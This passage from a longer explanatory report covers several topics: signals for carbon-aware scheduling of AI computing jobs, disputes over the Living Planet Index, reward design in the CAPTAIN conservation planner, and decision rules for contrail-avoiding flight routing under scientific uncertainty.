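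*CATS* (Chen and Zong, 2026) shows why it matters which cells a study reports. Chen and Zong simulated 600,000 AI tasks over 24 hours, with limited hardware and deadlines. Moving tasks between places cut emissions by 38.4 percent compared with running them as fast as possible, and moving them in time cut emissions by 16.1 percent. They used only marginal intensity for scheduling and accounting. Given the results from the 65 regions, it would be unwise to assume that the 16.1 percent cut would hold under a different signal.

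### Why researchers still disagree about the signals

The argument for marginal intensity is that it tracks cause and effect. When a data center delays a job, wind farms and nuclear plants usually produce as much as before, and only the marginal plants change their output. Chen and Zong chose marginal intensity for this reason, and Microsoft and the data provider WattTime have also promoted it.

Nobody can observe marginal carbon intensity directly. Wiesner and Kao (2025) point out in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* that market rules, transmission limits and the separate decisions of many operators all affect which plant responds to a small change in demand. Providers therefore estimate marginal intensity with models trained on past grid behavior, and different models can produce drastically different estimates. WattTime acknowledges that "marginal emissions are not directly measurable"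 and that it is hard to tell which models are closer to the truth. Electricity Maps, another large provider, has stopped offering marginal data.

Marginal intensity also describes only a small change in demand, so a scheduler can't use it to work out how many jobs it can move before a dirtier plant has to start. A permanent shift may also affect which plants get built. For example, on a sample day that Sukprasert and colleagues examined, Virginia's marginal intensity was lower at night, so a scheduler would move jobs there to the night. If enough companies did this, planners might have to add gas plants to meet the nighttime demand. Long-run marginal intensity accounts for such effects, but most regions don't have the data for it.

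Average intensity is much easier to check because anyone can calculate it from public data on what each type of plant produced. That makes it suitable for company accounts that an auditor has to verify. Its weakness, as in the small grid above, is that it divides up past emissions without measuring how moving a job would change emissions.

Marginal intensity is the relevant measure for a scheduler that is supposed to reduce emissions, but estimates of it are unreliable. Average intensity is more reliable because it measures something different. The marginal estimates still may not be good enough to act on, since a bad estimate of the marginal plant could also send jobs to the wrong hour.

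Wiesner and Kao propose using *excess power* instead, meaning electricity that a grid could produce at that moment but would otherwise waste. In their example grid of solar, coal and gas, solar output exceeds demand from 08:10 to 14:30, so excess power and marginal intensity both favor running jobs then. From 03:00 to 08:00, the coal plant produces too much because it can't slow down quickly. Excess power favors running jobs then too, but marginal intensity is high, which counts against it.

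Part of this disagreement comes from how they define marginal intensity, which they take to be the emission rate of the marginal plant. Sukprasert and colleagues define it as the change in total emissions caused by a change in demand. Under that definition, using surplus coal power has a marginal intensity of zero, because the plant would have burned the coal anyway. The example is therefore better evidence against the usual way of estimating marginal intensity than against the concept.

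Excess power is a practical signal because it is a quantity, so a scheduler knows when to stop adding jobs. Some grid operators already publish the data, including California's, which lists hourly curtailment (the power it turned away) by source and cause. But the proposal is a short position paper with one invented example, and the signal is no help when a grid has no surplus. Batteries can also absorb a surplus before anyone sees it.

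### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

Many companies calculate their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol. Its Scope 2 rules cover the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that a company buys. Under the 2015 version, companies report a location-based figure, which uses the average emissions intensity of the local grid. Companies with electricity contracts also report a market-based figure, which depends on what they bought. Neither figure uses marginal intensity.

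The GHG Protocol began revising these rules in 2022 and held a public consultation from October 2025 to January 2026. It proposed that large companies match their clean-electricity purchases to their consumption hour by hour and buy only from sources that could plausibly deliver the electricity to them. It also proposed that companies calculate the location-based figure using the most precise emission factors that are free, public and credible. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) covers nearly 1,100 responses. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups, and respondents disagreed about whether moving electricity use to cleaner hours reduces emissions.

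That last disagreement matters for schedulers. If a company applies a single yearly average to all its electricity, moving a job from night to noon doesn't change its location-based figure. With hourly averages, the data center in the small grid above could report a saving of 4.3 tonnes for a move that added 5 tonnes to the atmosphere. The hourly report would be more misleading about the effect of the move, even though its data were more precise and every number in it was accurate.

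The dispute over the market-based figure is different. Some respondents think strict matching rules are needed so that companies' money pays for new clean plants where and when they use electricity. Others think yearly matching with loose geographical limits attracts more buyers and so more investment. In July 2026 the organization's standards board discussed developing a separate metric for each view, with different claims attached. A poll described in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) found supermajority support in principle for separate metrics, but the board made no formal decision.

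GHG Protocol (2026) now plans another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028. The working groups are also developing a separate statement for the effects of a company's actions. Until the new standard is ready, companies that want to report these effects should list physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of actions separately, without subtracting one from another. In *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard*, Worland (2026) expects the rules on who is responsible for each tonne to shape climate regulation and companies' energy purchases.

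A designer shouldn't wait for the new standard before choosing which signal a scheduler should use, because a rule about what companies have to report can't establish which power plant responds when a job moves.

### Acting on the result

If the ranking stays the same under every serious measure, the designer can choose a measure for convenience but should still report the benefit as a range. Borella and colleagues recommend checking any contrail-avoidance scheme against several metrics and time horizons, and note that specialists in life-cycle assessment already use GWP and GTP, each over 20 and 100 years.

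This test works only if the list of measures is reasonable. Leaving out a serious rival makes a decision look safer than it is, while adding a measure that nobody defends can make any decision look doubtful. Borella and colleagues included an efficacy of 1, which climate models don't support, but they acknowledged this and explained that it represents a focus on radiative forcing alone.

If the ranking changes only in some cases, the system can act where the measures agree and leave the rest alone. For contrails, this can still capture much of the benefit. Borella and colleagues selected flights whose contrails trapped more than 100 gigajoules per kilometer and whose detour would do at least 100 times more good than harm. These flights made up 9.1 percent of those that formed contrails but accounted for 47 percent of the possible benefit. The number of flights that qualify depends strongly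 on the metric, so the researchers suggest using the 100-year GTP to select them, as a cautious choice.

A job scheduler could likewise delay a job only when both average and marginal intensity would be lower at the later time. In the small grid above, it would never move a job between night and noon. In the 36 regions with a negative correlation, it would probably find some suitable hours but give up much of the saving predicted by either signal. Moving jobs between regions looks more promising, because both signals showed a saving there. Agreement between the signals is still weaker evidence than a measured result, since both could be wrong about the same hour.

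If the ranking reverses in most cases, as it did when Sukprasert and colleagues moved jobs to different times, the designer should settle the dispute before letting the system act on a large scale.

The scheduler's designer first has to state the system's purpose. If it is to lower the company's location-based Scope 2 figure, the reporting rules already require an average emissions rate. If it is to reduce the CO2 that reaches the atmosphere, the designer needs to estimate how much each shift changes emissions, and has to find out whether the available marginal estimates are accurate enough in the regions where the company operates. In the meantime, the designer could restrict the scheduler to moving jobs into hours when the grid operator reports surplus power, and only up to the amount of the surplus.

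## Objectives without an agreed definition: biodiversity indices

A job scheduler designed to reduce CO2 emissions at least has a clear goal, but biodiversity is not a single quantity. It can mean the number of species in a place, the number of individual animals and plants, the species' risk of extinction, or how closely an ecosystem resembles its undisturbed state.

These quantities can move in different directions. Suppose an island's most common seabird falls from a million to half a million, the last 40 frogs of a rare species die, and ten foreign plant species take root. The island now has nine more species but about half as many animals, almost entirely because of the seabird's decline. The loss of the frog would affect a measure of extinction risk most, and all three changes would lower a measure of intactness. Even a perfect census would not show whether the island's biodiversity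 had gone up or down.

Evidence can help with part of the choice. For example, *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* defends measuring abundance partly because populations shrink before species disappear, so falling numbers give an early warning. But evidence cannot establish whether 40 rare frogs matter more than half a million common birds.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria et al., 2026) cites a compendium of more than 570 biodiversity metrics. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* relies on four: average changes in animal populations, changes in extinction risk, the intactness of ecosystems and documented extinctions. All four show that nature is in decline worldwide. That agreement helps a government decide whether to act, but a planner has to choose particular places and species, and the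 measures can easily conflict over which to choose.

### How the Living Planet Index works

The Living Planet Index is probably the best-known biodiversity measure. The Zoological Society of London calculates it with the conservation organization WWF from repeated counts of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. It is one of the indicators for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, an agreement among 196 countries.

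The calculation starts with the ratio between each population's size in one year and its size the year before. If r₁ to rₙ are the ratios for n populations, their geometric mean is

G = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

The index is 1 in 1970, and each later value is the previous year's value multiplied by G. To fill the gaps between counts, ZSL fits a smooth curve if there are six or more counts, and usually assumes a constant rate of change from one count to the next if there are fewer (Deinet, Marconi and colleagues, 2024, *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*).

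ZSL first averages populations of the same species, then the species within a group such as birds, then the groups within a region. Groups and regions with more known species get more weight, to make up for the scarcity of data from the tropics. Land, freshwater and sea count equally in the final figure. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017) introduced the weights in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, where the same data showed a 58 percent decline with the weights and a 20 percent decline without them.

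The table shows the geometric mean for three simple cases without weights.

| Case | Index | Total number of animals |
|---|---|---|
| One population of 100 halves and another of 100 doubles | 1.00 | Up 25% |
| One population of 1,000 halves and another of 10 doubles | 1.00 | Down 49% |
| Nine populations of 100 are stable and a tenth falls from 100 to 1 | 0.63 | Down 9.9% |

In the first two cases, the index is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, because halving and doubling cancel out whatever the size of the population. In the third, it is 0.01^(1/10) = 0.63. A newspaper could correctly report an average decline of 37 percent, even though nine of the ten populations had not declined.

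In the 2026 edition of the Living Planet Index, the average decline across 35,803 populations was 73 percent between 1970 and 2022. Yet only 50 percent of those populations were declining, while 43 percent were increasing and 7 percent were stable, according to Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*. Headlines often wrongly claim that the world has lost 73 percent of its wildlife.

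### What an optimizer paid by the index would do

Suppose a government paid a conservation agency according to the index, or used the index to train a planning program. If two populations had the same weight, increasing one from 10 to 20 would raise the index as much as increasing the other from 10,000 to 20,000. The agency or program would then favor the populations that were easiest to double, probably small ones of fast-breeding species. Some of this would be good conservation, since small populations are often the closest to disappearing.

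The optimizer could also leave one population depleted and offset the loss with growth in others. In the third case in the table, the index would return to 1.00 if the nine stable populations each grew by 67 percent, with the tenth still down by 99 percent.

The weights would also affect its choices. Among African freshwater animals, fish have a weight of 0.590 and mammals 0.009, so a given percentage increase in fish as a group would raise the index about 65 times as much as the same increase in mammals. If only a few populations represent a heavily weighted group, saving those few would raise the index as much as saving the whole group. Increases in insects or plants would not raise it at all.

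It might be even easier to change which populations people count. If counting starts after a population has collapsed, the collapse never enters the index. There is no sign that anyone has manipulated the Living Planet Index this way, but the choice of populations matters a great deal to its results. The reported decline went from 69 percent in the 2022 edition to 73 percent in the 2024 edition, and Ritchie explains that almost none of the difference came from declines in the last few years. The whole line had shifted because ZSL added new data and dropped non-native species. An agency paid by the change between editions would have lost money largely because the database changed.

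### The dispute over the 73 percent

The 2024 edition also gave a decline of 73 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 67 to 78 percent. *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) argued that the method exaggerates declines. ZSL's researchers responded in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation* (McRae, Marconi and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026). The critics answered the first version in *Reply to: Maximising time-series inclusion* (Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova). Some of the critics' points are about mathematics and others are about which data to include.

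The clearest mathematical problem is that counting errors can make a stable population appear to shrink. Suppose a population always has three animals. One survey counts three and then five, and another counts three and then one. The errors of plus two and minus two cancel out, but the geometric mean of the ratios 5/3 and 1/3 is about 0.75, so the population appears to have shrunk by a quarter. The effect is worst for small populations with only a few counts, and the database has many of those. Storch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate how much of the reported decline comes from this effect.

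The critics proposed leaving out populations with fewer than five counts, but then the result depends on which populations remain. McRae and colleagues found that the critics' full set of changes removed 35 percent of the land populations, and 79 percent of those in the tropical Americas. Latin America and the Caribbean have the steepest decline in the index, at 95 percent, so leaving out these populations makes the global decline look smaller whether or not their counts are accurate. Keeping them brings in counting errors, but without them the sample is dominated by Europe and North America. Storch and colleagues would still drop the sparsest series, though they call this "probably a matter of taste".

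Zeros cause a different problem, because nobody can calculate a growth ratio from zero. ZSL therefore adds 1 percent of the population's average count to every value in the series. If the average is 100, a fall from 100 to 0 becomes a fall from 101 to 1. Zeros are more common at the end of a series than at the beginning, since researchers seldom start monitoring a species where it is absent. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed all the zeros, the decline in their version of the index shrank from 67 to 48 percent.

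McRae and colleagues objected that this ignores real local extinctions. They also pointed out that the critics had switched off a cap that limits any one-year change to a factor of ten, and that this exaggerated the effect of the critics' changes by 9 percent. Storch and colleagues replied that the cap only replaces one artificial number with another, and that researchers should track extinctions separately.

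This technical argument also involves a value choice about how much a local extinction should count. With the added 1 percent, a sudden local extinction lowers the index as much as six or seven halvings of the population. With the cap, it counts as a little over three halvings, and with the zeros removed it has no effect. Better field data could show which zeros are real extinctions but could not settle how much they should count.

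A later simulation supports the critics' concern about zeros. In *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*, Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues, a group that includes four ZSL researchers, created thousands of stable populations and calculated an unweighted index for them. Deleting values to match the gaps in the real database barely changed the result, but inserting zeros where the database has them made the stable populations appear to decline. All the inserted zeros were false, whereas some in the database are real extinctions, so the simulation shows how sensitive the index is to zeros but not that the reported decline is an artifact. When the researchers treated the zeros in the real data as missing, the index still declined.

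The critics also worried about the 1970s, when few populations had counts. They gave the example of a single viper population, the only one representing reptiles and amphibians on land in Europe and northern Asia from 1974 to 1977. Including its four counts changed the region's final index from 1.72 to 0.83, turning a large increase into a decline. ZSL has left these vipers out since 2020, though Storch and colleagues say that other populations still have too much influence. Poor data from the 1970s can't explain the overall trend in the global index, however. McRae and colleagues recalculated it with starting years of 1980, 1990 and 2000 and found declines of 2.5 to 2.8 percent a year, about the same as from 1970.

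Both sides agree that they can't measure the true decline. McRae and colleagues say they have no benchmark to check the index against, and ZSL is keeping its method for now. Storch and colleagues argue that ZSL's main decisions all push the index downward, but they accept that they haven't shown that their alternatives are better or that the real declines are smaller. The database may miss habitats that people destroyed before anyone surveyed them.

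The critics make a fairly strong case against how the index treats zeros and very short series, but their corrections alone don't remove the decline. Their summary, *The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes*, reports that the decline becomes indistinguishable from zero only when they also drop the weights for species-rich regions. Whether to use those weights depends on the index's purpose, because an index needs some correction for tropical species missing from its data only if it is meant to represent all vertebrate species rather than just the monitored populations.

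### How AI planners encode biodiversity

A planning system based on reinforcement learning needs a *reward*, a number that it learns to increase by trial and error. CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence), a research system of this kind, divides a map into cells and uses a neural network to rank them for protection. During training, CAPTAIN simulates how species fare under different plans and adjusts the network toward plans with higher rewards.

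Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, trained CAPTAIN with three rewards and compared the results with protecting cells at random, averaged over 250 simulations. When rewarded for losing as few species as possible, CAPTAIN protected 26 percent more species. When rewarded for preserving the most commercially valuable species, such as timber trees, it reduced species losses by only 10.9 percent.

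The third reward was for protected area. CAPTAIN bought the cheapest cells and protected 27.6 percent more of them, but species losses were 13.6 percent higher than under random protection. This difference wasn't statistically significant because losses varied so much between simulations, so the safest conclusion is that maximizing area didn't reliably benefit species.

Governments face the same incentive. Nearly 200 nations have committed to protecting 30 percent of their territory, and *The 30 by 30 biodiversity commitment and financial disclosure* points out that they could comply most easily by protecting the cheapest areas. Colombia's biodiversity credits have a similar weakness, since each credit represents one hectare regardless of how many species benefit.

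A newer version of CAPTAIN plans the restoration of damaged land, with a reward that combines three goals:

R = w_C × carbon + w_X × biodiversity + w_B × budget

The carbon term is the share of lost carbon that restoration recovers, and the budget term is higher for cheaper plans. The biodiversity term depends on the share of each species' population that lives in restored cells. It gives more weight to species at greater risk, using categories modeled on the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. The weights are 1 for Least Concern, 8 for Near Threatened, 16 for Vulnerable, 32 for Endangered and 64 for Critically Endangered.

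Silvestro and colleagues (2026) kept the budget weight at 0.5 and divided the other 0.5 between carbon and biodiversity in five ways. Even a low to moderate weight on biodiversity led to plans that helped threatened species disproportionately and captured only slightly less carbon. However, the simulation lowers a species' risk category when the species occupies restored cells covering more of its natural range. Some of the improvement is therefore built into the scoring, and only field surveys could show whether real populations would recover.

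Small details of such a reward can create loopholes. CAPTAIN gives a full score for any risk category with no species left in it. If extinct species dropped out of the simulation, the system could earn that score by letting the last Critically Endangered species go extinct. CAPTAIN avoids this by keeping extinct species in the highest-risk category.

### Changing the attitude to risk

*Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) tested a risk-averse version of CAPTAIN on data for 583 marine species around New Zealand. This version trained on the worst quarter of simulated outcomes instead of all of them. The table shows how many species ended up in each risk category.

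| | Least Concern | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 395 | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Trained on all outcomes | 540 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Trained on the worst quarter | 548 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The researchers concluded that risk aversion didn't help because their simulation contained almost no risk. It used a single climate scenario and mild disturbances, and each trained planner got identical results in all ten test runs. A designer who wants a cautious planner would first have to simulate futures that differ enough for caution to affect the results.

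The choice of measure also affects which planner looks better. The risk-averse planner left fewer species Near Threatened or worse (35 against 43), but more species Endangered or worse (7 against 5). Both planners left 15 species threatened, meaning Vulnerable or worse. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so these small differences may be due to chance.

### Combining several measures

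A single index makes an objective easy to explain and audit. That may be enough for a public report, but an optimizer will sacrifice anything the index leaves out, as CAPTAIN did when its only reward was area.

A weighted sum can include more goals, but it lets a gain in one offset a loss in another. Its weights are also hard to interpret. Few people would realize that the neutral-sounding choice of 0.25 each for carbon and biodiversity in CAPTAIN makes recovering a tenth of the lost carbon worth as much as a rise of a tenth in the biodiversity score.

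Setting a minimum for each species prevents such exchanges. Marxan, the most widely used conservation planning software, searches for the cheapest set of areas that meets a target for every species, such as protecting at least 10 percent of its range. But the same 10 percent may be more than a widespread tree needs and too little to protect one that grows on a single hill, and a plan scores no better for exceeding the minimum.

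The budget may also be too small to meet every target. Silvestro and colleagues (2022) tested both programs with a 10 percent target for each of 1,517 tree species in Madagascar and a budget that could protect at most a tenth of the land. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68 percent of its runs, and Marxan did so in at most 2 percent. CAPTAIN's developers ran the comparison, and they used a fixed budget, whereas Marxan normally looks for the cheapest way to meet its targets. When no plan can meet every target, someone has to decide which species will get less protection than their target requires.

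The designer's remaining option is to calculate several plans and let people choose, as the five carbon and biodiversity weightings allow. But varying the weights can miss good compromises. Suppose plan A scores 100 for carbon and 0 for biodiversity, plan C scores 0 and 100, and plan B scores 40 on both. With weights that add up to 1, B always scores 40, while the better of A and C scores at least 50. An optimizer would therefore never select B, though many people might prefer it. To find plans like B, the designer can set a minimum for one goal and maximize the other, then repeat with different minimums.

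Showing people the trade-offs also raises the question of who chooses between them. More lions near a village, for example, may improve a biodiversity score but increase the risk to villagers. Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*, call for Indigenous and local communities to take part in planning, and warn that AI can reinforce existing power structures.

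For a system that chooses land to protect or restore, it is probably best to set minimum levels to prevent irreversible losses, such as the extinction of a species, and to show decision-makers the trade-offs among the plans that meet those levels. Each plan should also come with scores on measures that the optimizer didn't use, as in the swapping test for contrails and electricity, so that people can see what the plan would sacrifice.

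## Choosing a decision rule when the science is unsettled

When rival scientific accounts imply different actions, a designer needs a *decision rule*, a way to choose without knowing which account is right. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several, and two reasonable rules can lead to opposite choices on the same problem.

Suppose a flight planner can route an aircraft around a patch of humid air. The detour burns extra fuel, which causes 1 unit of warming. The contrail it avoids would have caused 3 units under one account and 0.5 under another, and the designer gives the first account a probability of 0.6. The table shows the warming each action prevents, minus the warming from extra fuel.

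| | Strong contrail (probability 0.6) | Weak contrail (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute | +2 | −0.5 |
| Don't reroute | 0 | 0 |

Four common rules treat this table differently:

- **Expected value** weights each result by its probability. Rerouting scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +1.0, so the planner reroutes.
- **Worst case** compares the worst result of each action. That is −0.5 for rerouting and 0 for staying on course, so the planner doesn't reroute.
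- **Minimax regret** looks at the gap between an action's result and the best result available under the same account. Rerouting has a regret of 0.5 if the contrail is weak, and staying on course has a regret of 2 if it is strong. The planner picks the action with the smaller maximum, so it reroutes.
- **Worst-case expected value** replaces the single probability with a set of them. If p is the probability of a strong contrail, rerouting has an expected value of 2p − 0.5(1 − p), or 2.5p − 0.5. This is positive when p is above 0.2, so the planner reroutes only if every probability in the set is above 0.2.

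### Expected value needs a probability

The main argument for expected value is that it keeps choices consistent. Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximizing an expected value with a single set of probabilities. One of the conditions is the sure-thing principle. If you would reroute on learning that the contrail was strong, and also on learning that it was weak, you should reroute without knowing which.

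Savage's proof doesn't determine what the probabilities should be. An expert who thinks a strong contrail has a probability of 0.6 gets +1.0 from the table, and one who thinks it is 0.1 gets −0.25. Both experts are consistent, and if the evidence doesn't favor either probability, neither can defend their number to the other.

What the probability describes also matters. Suppose the planner reroutes 100 such flights. If the 0.6 is about the weather, so that each flight has its own independent chance of a strong contrail, about 60 detours gain 2 units and about 40 lose 0.5, and the total will almost certainly be close to +100. But if the 0.6 is the designer's confidence in a theory about all contrails, the total will be either +200 or −50, with a 40 percent chance of the loss. The expected value is +100 in both cases, so the rule treats them as equally good.

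Averaging several models hides differences in their scientific assumptions. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) discusses a firm that sells hurricane forecasts to insurers and combines 13 models into a weighted average. Some of the models assume that the quiet hurricane seasons of the 1970s and 1980s were part of a natural ocean cycle, so they could return. Others assume that cooling from airborne particles, mostly volcanic, caused them, and so predict more hurricanes.

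Roussos and colleagues object that models can produce the same average whether they agree closely or disagree widely, even though an insurer might want to be more careful when they disagree. The weights are also unreliable, because they depend on how well each model reproduces past hurricanes, and there are at most 120 years of usable data. Experts disagree about how to score the models, and different scoring methods can give different weights. Roussos and colleagues conclude that averages are a safe guide only when the uncertainty is known to be small, there are enough data to score the models and different scoring methods give similar results.

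### Worst cases depend on the list of theories

A worst-case rule needs no probabilities, and it guarantees a minimum result as long as one of the listed theories is true. But the designer has to decide which theories to list. If the designer leaves out the weak-contrail theory, the worst result of rerouting becomes +2 and the rule favors rerouting.

Suppose a researcher adds a third account, in which this contrail would have cooled the climate by 2 units. The worst result of rerouting then drops from −0.5 to −3, however unlikely the new account is. Minimax regret switches to staying on course, because rerouting now has a maximum regret of 3, against 2 for staying. If the third account is given a probability of 5 percent, the expected value of rerouting falls only from 1.0 to 0.8.

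*The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* estimates that contrails do about 0.15 times as much economic damage as aviation's CO2. The ratio ranges from 0.02 to 2 under defensible assumptions about how much weight to give future damage, how global temperature will change and how strongly contrails warm the climate. At 0.15, detours that burned 1 percent more fuel would have to cut contrail damage by about 7 percent to break even. The required cut would be 50 percent at 0.02 and only 0.5 percent at 2. A planner who went by the worst case would have to require the 50 percent cut, but that requirement would no longer apply if someone removed the least favorable assumptions from the list.

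The worst-case rule's answer also depends on whether the table shows total warming or, like the one above, changes relative to staying on course. Rerouting causes 1 unit of total warming under either account, while staying on course causes 3 units under one and 0.5 under the other. In a table of totals, the worst case is 1 unit for rerouting and 3 for staying on course, so the rule favors rerouting. Expected value and minimax regret each give the same answer with either table.

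Both tables describe the same flight. The first suits a designer who thinks the planner must never make things worse by acting, and the second suits one who cares as much about harm the planner fails to prevent as about harm it causes. Choosing between them is a value judgment, and a designer who picks a worst-case rule should make that judgment openly.

### Regret and "no-regret" policies

Minimax regret accounts for losses from doing nothing without requiring probabilities. Savage proposed it in 1951 as an alternative to fellow statistician Abraham Wald's worst-case rule.

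The best-known flaw of minimax regret, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954, is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the planner finds a shortcut that saves 4 units of warming from fuel but forms two more contrails like the first. The shortcut scores −2 if contrails are strong (4 − 6) and +3 if they are weak (4 − 1). This raises the best available result for weak contrails from 0 to +3, so the maximum regrets become 3.5 for rerouting, 3 for staying on course and 4 for the shortcut. The planner now stays on course, although it would have rerouted if it had never found the shortcut. An optimizer that searches through thousands of routes could have this problem often.

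People in the contrail debate often reason in terms of regret without naming the rule. T&E (2026), a European campaign group for cleaner transport, calls avoiding the most damaging contrails "a clear no-regret option", because the harm from inaction could be large and the risk of acting too early is small. *The climate opportunities and risks of contrail avoidance* supports this with a simulation in which the extra CO2 from avoidance causes about a hundredth as much warming as the avoided contrails would have. Phasing in avoidance between 2035 and 2045 would recover 9 percent of the remaining warming before the 2 °C limit, and a ten-year delay could cut that to 2 percent.

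Other researchers, quoted by GreenAir News, had "serious reservations" about recommending any definite course of action until someone had measured the effects better. They were more worried about burning fuel without any benefit.

"No-regret" can also mean almost the opposite of minimax regret. In the February 2026 preprint of *Concept of risk-aware contrail avoidance strategies*, Borella, Steer and colleagues used it for a policy that requires zero risk of accidentally harming the climate. They later softened the requirement to "as low as possible". In the flight table, minimax regret favors the detour, while the zero-risk policy forbids it because it has a 40 percent chance of losing 0.5.

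### Sets of probabilities and confidence

In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described why people might want more than one probability for the same event. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because red and black would each need a chance below one half, and their chances have to add up to 1.

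Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler weakened Savage's conditions in 1989 to allow for such preferences. They proved that a person who meets the new conditions acts as if they had a set of probabilities and compared actions by the lowest expected value each has across that set. A designer working with contested science can therefore admit that experts' estimates range from 0.3 to 0.7 without picking a number in between. The flight planner would reroute, because even at 0.3 the detour has an expected value of +0.25.

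The drawback is that the decision depends only on the least favorable probability. If one panel of experts gives a range of 0.19 to 0.95, the planner stays on course. If another gives 0.21 to 0.30, it reroutes, even though most of the first panel's range is far more favorable. A wide set can also cause extreme caution. According to Roussos and colleagues, insurers who used one might have to stop selling much of today's hurricane cover.

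The economist Brian Hill proposed choosing the range of probabilities according to how much is at stake. Roussos and colleagues adapted this *confidence approach* to groups of scientific models. The decision-maker starts with a narrow range and adds wider ranges around it. A wider range deserves more confidence because it is more likely to contain the right answer. Important decisions call for more confidence, so the decision-maker uses a wider range for them.

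One illustration of the approach is an insurer that sells a single $100,000 contract against a hurricane striking Fort Lauderdale. In ten invented models, the yearly probability of a strike is between 0.61 and 0.92 percent. The insurer has to hold $100,000 in reserve at a cost of 5 percent, or $5,000 a year, and adds the expected payout to that cost to get its minimum price.

| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
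|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the models | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Top of the medium-confidence range | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Weighted average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

Insurers told the researchers that they do inflate the average like this, but have no principled way to decide by how much. The confidence approach gives a reason for a smaller margin.

In the flight example, a designer might accept a probability of 0.6 with low confidence, a range of 0.4 to 0.8 with medium confidence and a range of 0.1 to 0.9 with high confidence. The lowest expected values of rerouting are then +1.0, +0.5 and −0.25. The planner would reroute unless the stakes required high confidence.

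If higher stakes require more confidence, an automated planner could approve every detour individually, because each has low stakes, while an airline using the same rule might reject a standing policy of making those detours across thousands of flights. Rejecting the policy makes sense if all the detours rely on one disputed theory, because they could then all fail together, but it makes much less sense if their errors are independent. The designer therefore has to decide whether to assess the stakes per flight or across the fleet before setting the confidence level.

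The ranges can also be hard to justify. Roussos and colleagues offer several ways to build them, depending on whether anyone can identify a best model or rank the others. If neither is possible and no statistical method is defensible, they fall back on the full range of the models' results, which brings back the caution they wanted to avoid.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making* for problems where people can't agree on the models or the probabilities. Analysts simulate a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then look for the conditions under which it fails and try to change the plan so that it fails less often.

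Rerouting adds net warming whenever the avoided contrail would have caused less than 1 unit of warming. Suppose that of 100 possible detours, 60 avoid strong contrails and 40 avoid weak ones, for a total net benefit of 100 units. Analysts find that most of the weak contrails form by day or inside thick cirrus, so they limit detours to clear nights. If the remaining detours avoid 50 strong contrails and 10 weak ones, the net benefit is 95 units. The new plan gives up 5 percent of the expected benefit and reduces the number of harmful detours from 40 to 10.

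This method can produce a better option, whereas the other rules only choose among existing ones. People who disagree about the probabilities may still agree on the new option. Lempert and Collins compared the approach with expected value in 2007, using a simulated lake that pollution could suddenly and perhaps irreversibly spoil. They found that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

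But the method depends on which futures the analysts simulate and what result they count as a failure. The share of simulated futures in which a plan succeeds is not its probability of success, because that share depends on how the analysts chose the futures.

Borella and colleagues tested a similar idea on 1,747 transatlantic flights from 12 days in 2024. They planned each route with a single weather forecast, then checked it against 50 forecasts and different settings of the CoCiP contrail simulation. Of the detours that looked beneficial in the single forecast, 55 percent had more than a 5 percent risk of harming the climate, and 76 percent exceeded the lowest risk tolerance. The safest detours also tended to have the largest benefits, so a cautious airline would keep many of the most valuable ones.

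In another version, the planner drew up a candidate route for each of the 50 forecasts, threw out those that were too risky and picked the remaining route with the highest average benefit. Even at the lowest risk tolerance, this gave a 52 percent higher potential benefit than planning with one forecast, probably because a route designed for a single forecast often works poorly under the others. So caution doesn't have to reduce the benefit if the planner has enough routes to choose from.

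However, these risks cover only the weather and CoCiP's settings. Borella and colleagues left out the efficacy of contrails and structural flaws in CoCiP, and they say such uncertainties must be addressed before airlines avoid contrails on a large scale. A detour that passes all 50 forecasts may still fail under a different theory of how contrails warm the surface.

### A dispute over the odds of helping the climate

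In *Trade-offs in aviation impacts on climate favour non-CO2 mitigation* (*Nature*, July 2025), Michael Prather, Andrew Gettelman and Joyce Penner tried to calculate the probability that such a trade succeeds. According to a university announcement by Vasich (2025), *Smarter flight decisions can cool the planet, UC Irvine study shows*, they found that cutting contrails by 3 to 5 percent can outweigh a 1 percent increase in CO2 over 100 years. Voigt (2025) wrote in *Solving aviation's climate-action conundrum* that the new tool "cuts through the uncertainties".

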